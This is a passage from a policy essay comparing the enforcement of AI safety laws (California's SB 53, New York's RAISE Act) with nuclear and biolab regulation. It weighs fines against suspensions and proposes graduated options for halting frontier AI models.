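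Counting orders misses most shutdowns caused by safety problems. By 2006 the Union of Concerned Scientists had counted 51 times that an American reactor stayed shut for a year or longer, mostly to restore safety. In such cases the owner usually shuts the reactor down without being ordered to, and the NRC then sends a letter recording the owner's promise not to restart without the NRC's agreement. Fort Calhoun, in Nebraska, stayed shut on those terms from 2011 to the end of 2013. Owners cooperate partly because they know the NRC could issue an order if they refused.

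This is the best argument that regulators rarely suspend licences because licensees stop when asked informally. It applies better to reactors than to laboratories because anyone can see that a reactor is off. It also depends on licensees having a licence to lose. An AI developer needs no licence to operate, so it could refuse a state's request to stop using a model during an investigation without risking one.

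### Fines of $1 million under state AI laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It lets the state's attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer that fails to publish its safety framework, breaks that framework, makes false statements about its risks or does not report a serious incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the audit requirement as a first for a state.

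California appears not to have fined anyone under SB 53 by early December 2026. The first public accusation came from an outsider, as at Texas A&M. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the group had misread the framework.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks. The law relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and it gives the government ways to check. A modest fine may be enough to make a company file a report it has already written, but it is much less likely to make the company delay a valuable product.

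A $1 million penalty equals less than 18 hours of sales for a developer just above $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold at which California's and New York's heavier duties begin. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, it equals 26 minutes of sales. Texas A&M paid the same amount for violations in a handful of laboratories, and it also lost a year of research.

A simple example, with invented numbers, shows how large a fine would have to be. Suppose that a developer can earn an extra $50 million by skipping a month of safety testing, and that it has a one in four chance of being caught. The fine would have to satisfy

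1/4 × fine > $50 million

and so would have to exceed $200 million. If the model earns $50 million a month, a suspension would have the same effect once it lasted more than four months. A suspension has the advantage that its cost rises automatically with the value of the model, so legislators do not have to keep raising it.

Fines for several violations can add up under SB 53, and bad publicity or the loss of cautious customers may cost a developer more than the fines. Legislators could also set fines as a percentage of revenue. The EU's AI Act does this for general-purpose models, with a maximum of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, that would be $600 million.

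### California against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards and that OpenAI endangered the public. These allegations go further than late paperwork, and a court that agreed with them could in principle order OpenAI to change how it works as well as to pay.

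Suing is also slow. The NRC shut Peach Bottom a week after the tip about sleeping operators, and the company had to prove that it was fit to restart. California took four months to file its suit, and the state has to prove its case while OpenAI keeps operating. The delay protects OpenAI if the accusation is wrong. But if the safeguards are as poor as the state alleges, they could stay that way until the case ends, unless OpenAI improves them voluntarily or a judge orders it to sooner.

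### Suspending a model that businesses rely on

A regulator with the power to suspend an AI developer might be afraid to use it. Few outsiders noticed when the CDC closed Fort Detrick's laboratories and research stopped, and other power stations made up the electricity when the NRC closed Peach Bottom. But a widely used model may be answering patients' questions and running parts of thousands of companies' software, so switching it off overnight could do harm. There are also so few frontier developers that suspending one could remove a large share of the industry's capacity, whereas Fort Detrick was one of 247 registered institutions.

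The government's withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 shows that officials will sometimes take a model out of use. But the withdrawal lasted less than three weeks, and customers could still use Anthropic's older models. It is weaker evidence of what officials would do if a fault affected every model a company sold, or if hospitals had spent two years building on the faulty model.

A regulator would find it easier to act if it had options short of a complete shutdown, as the select-agent programme does. It could let a developer keep its existing models in service but forbid it to train a new one, or stop the company's internal AI agents from reaching the internet. It could also make the company remove one dangerous capability from the public version of a model. In a more serious case, it could order a return to the previous version, and the developer could keep the suspended model's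 weights in secure storage, as a suspended laboratory keeps its vials. The regulator could then restore approval in stages, as happened at Fort Detrick.

Those options need preparation. A licence could require each developer to keep an earlier, tested version ready to take over, and require operators of hospitals and power grids to be able to switch to another supplier. The developer and its largest customers could practise switching once a year, as reactor owners practise for emergencies, so that any customer that could not manage it would find out during a drill.
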